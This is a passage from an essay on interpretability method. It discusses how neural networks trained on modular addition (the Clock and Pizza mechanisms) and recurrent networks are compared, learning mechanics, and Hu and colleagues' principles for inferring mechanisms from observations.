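The result for weights may partly reflect how the difference was measured. Huang and colleagues matched the neurons of two networks as closely as possible, then measured the distance between their weights. Doubling every weight would double that distance without changing the pattern of connections, and harder tasks moved weights further from their starting values. All the networks were of one simple type, so their similarity is weak evidence that a brain would use the same dynamics.

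### Where to look for a principle

The research on addition and on recurrent networks is a search for what stays constant across systems. The best reason for this search is that only a description of what stays constant can apply to a network whose internals nobody has examined. But any two networks that solve the same task have at least that task in common, so a vague enough description will always fit both.

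In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording suggested explaining a network's architecture, learning rule and objective rather than its trained weights. They reasoned that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights. They also conjectured that the rules of learning and development in brains may be simpler than the brains they produce.

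Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call their version of this programme learning mechanics. In its simplest form, each training step changes the weights θ by

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ),

where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η sets the size of the step. Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory that predicts average quantities, such as how performance improves with size, and they compare it to physics, with mechanistic interpretability as the biology.

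This approach can explain why the addition network got its training pairs right early on but kept failing on new ones until about 10,000 passes through the data. The finished weights do not show this history, but Nanda and colleagues traced it by removing the five frequencies from the network's output at different stages of training and measuring the loss on the training pairs. Removing them raised the loss by more and more from about 1,400 passes to 9,400, so the network was already replacing memorised answers with rotation while it still did poorly on new pairs. Then the memorised answers faded, because training penalised large weights. Without this penalty or another form of regularisation, the network never learned to handle new pairs.

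However, knowing the training code isn't enough to explain a particular network. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the settings or the initial weights could lead a network to learn a different algorithm. A good theory of learning should predict which algorithm it will learn, and their result on attention and width is a step towards such a theory. Until we have one, we have to look inside a network to find out which algorithm it uses.

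John Krakauer and colleagues argued in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) that researchers should analyse behaviour carefully before they study neurons. Parts make little sense until we know what the system is doing, which is also the point of the top of Marr's three levels. The addition networks support this, provided that "behaviour" means more than right answers. The Clock and Pizza networks both answered every pair correctly, but their scores differed in a way that the Pizza mechanism later explained. Still, behaviour can rarely single out one mechanism, since millions of circuits produced bursts in the right order.

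*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on specific safety problems, with tasks that measure whether a method helps. These tasks can reveal that a method is failing, which an appealing explanation of a large model may not. But a partial model can do well on the chosen task and fail on the next. For example, on a single circle, the Clock formula ranks the answers in the same order as the Pizza formula, because the Pizza formula's extra factor multiplies all the scores for a pair of inputs equally. The Clock formula would therefore predict a Pizza network's answers well but not show which inputs are close to failing.

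### Testing the principles of inference

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for getting from observations to mechanisms. Researchers should treat their choice of what to study, such as neurons or populations, as a hypothesis. They should distinguish information that is present from information the system uses, whether a part has an effect from what role it plays, and the roles of parts from how the parts are organised. Finally, they should look for what stays the same across conditions and reconsider their original choice of what to study. The addition networks are a good test of these principles because we can ask which wrong explanations each one would have ruled out.

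Testing whether a network uses a piece of information can rule out an explanation that depends on it. Six frequencies stood out in the embedding of Nanda's network, but the later parts used only five. An explanation that gave the sixth an important role would fail if removing that frequency didn't hurt the network's performance. As with any single removal, this test could mislead if a backup took over the role of the removed part.

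Asking what role each part plays rules out the Clock as an explanation of the network with constant attention. Showing that the circles matter would not have been enough, because the Clock and its rival both need them. The test required a rival that predicted something different, in this case weaker scores for inputs that are nearly opposite. Asking how the parts are organised can also rule out an explanation. If the five frequencies in Nanda's network had been spare copies of one another, the network could have lost any one without harm, but removing each one made it perform worse.

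The other two principles mainly show what is missing. It is sensible to treat the choice of what to study as a hypothesis, but we still need to know what would count against that choice. Zhong and colleagues compared gradients and scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the shapes formed by groups of neurons, and they reached opposite conclusions about whether the algorithms differ. The principle is a reason to take both conclusions seriously, but it doesn't help us decide which is right.

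Looking for what stays the same has a similar weakness, because researchers can usually find something shared by making the description more abstract. The search can exclude an explanation only if the shared description also rules out some network behavior, as the prediction about the number of frequencies does. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that circuits in language models can keep the same algorithm during training while the components that run it change. The algorithm would be a useful constant, since researchers could use it to predict what to look for in a later version of the model.

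Hu and colleagues add that, for all five principles, every conclusion depends on how researchers measured the system. In Huang's experiments, a measure of how activity changes over time showed networks becoming more alike on harder tasks, but a comparison of their activity patterns did not show the same trends. Researchers who claim that networks "converge" therefore have to name the property that converges. Hu and colleagues want researchers to apply the principles repeatedly rather than as a checklist, but they give no rule for when the evidence is sufficient. They are firm that a mechanism found in a trained network can only suggest a hypothesis about the outside world, and that testing it takes independent evidence. Even if every artificial network did addition by rotation, researchers would still need recordings and interventions to find out whether any brain does.
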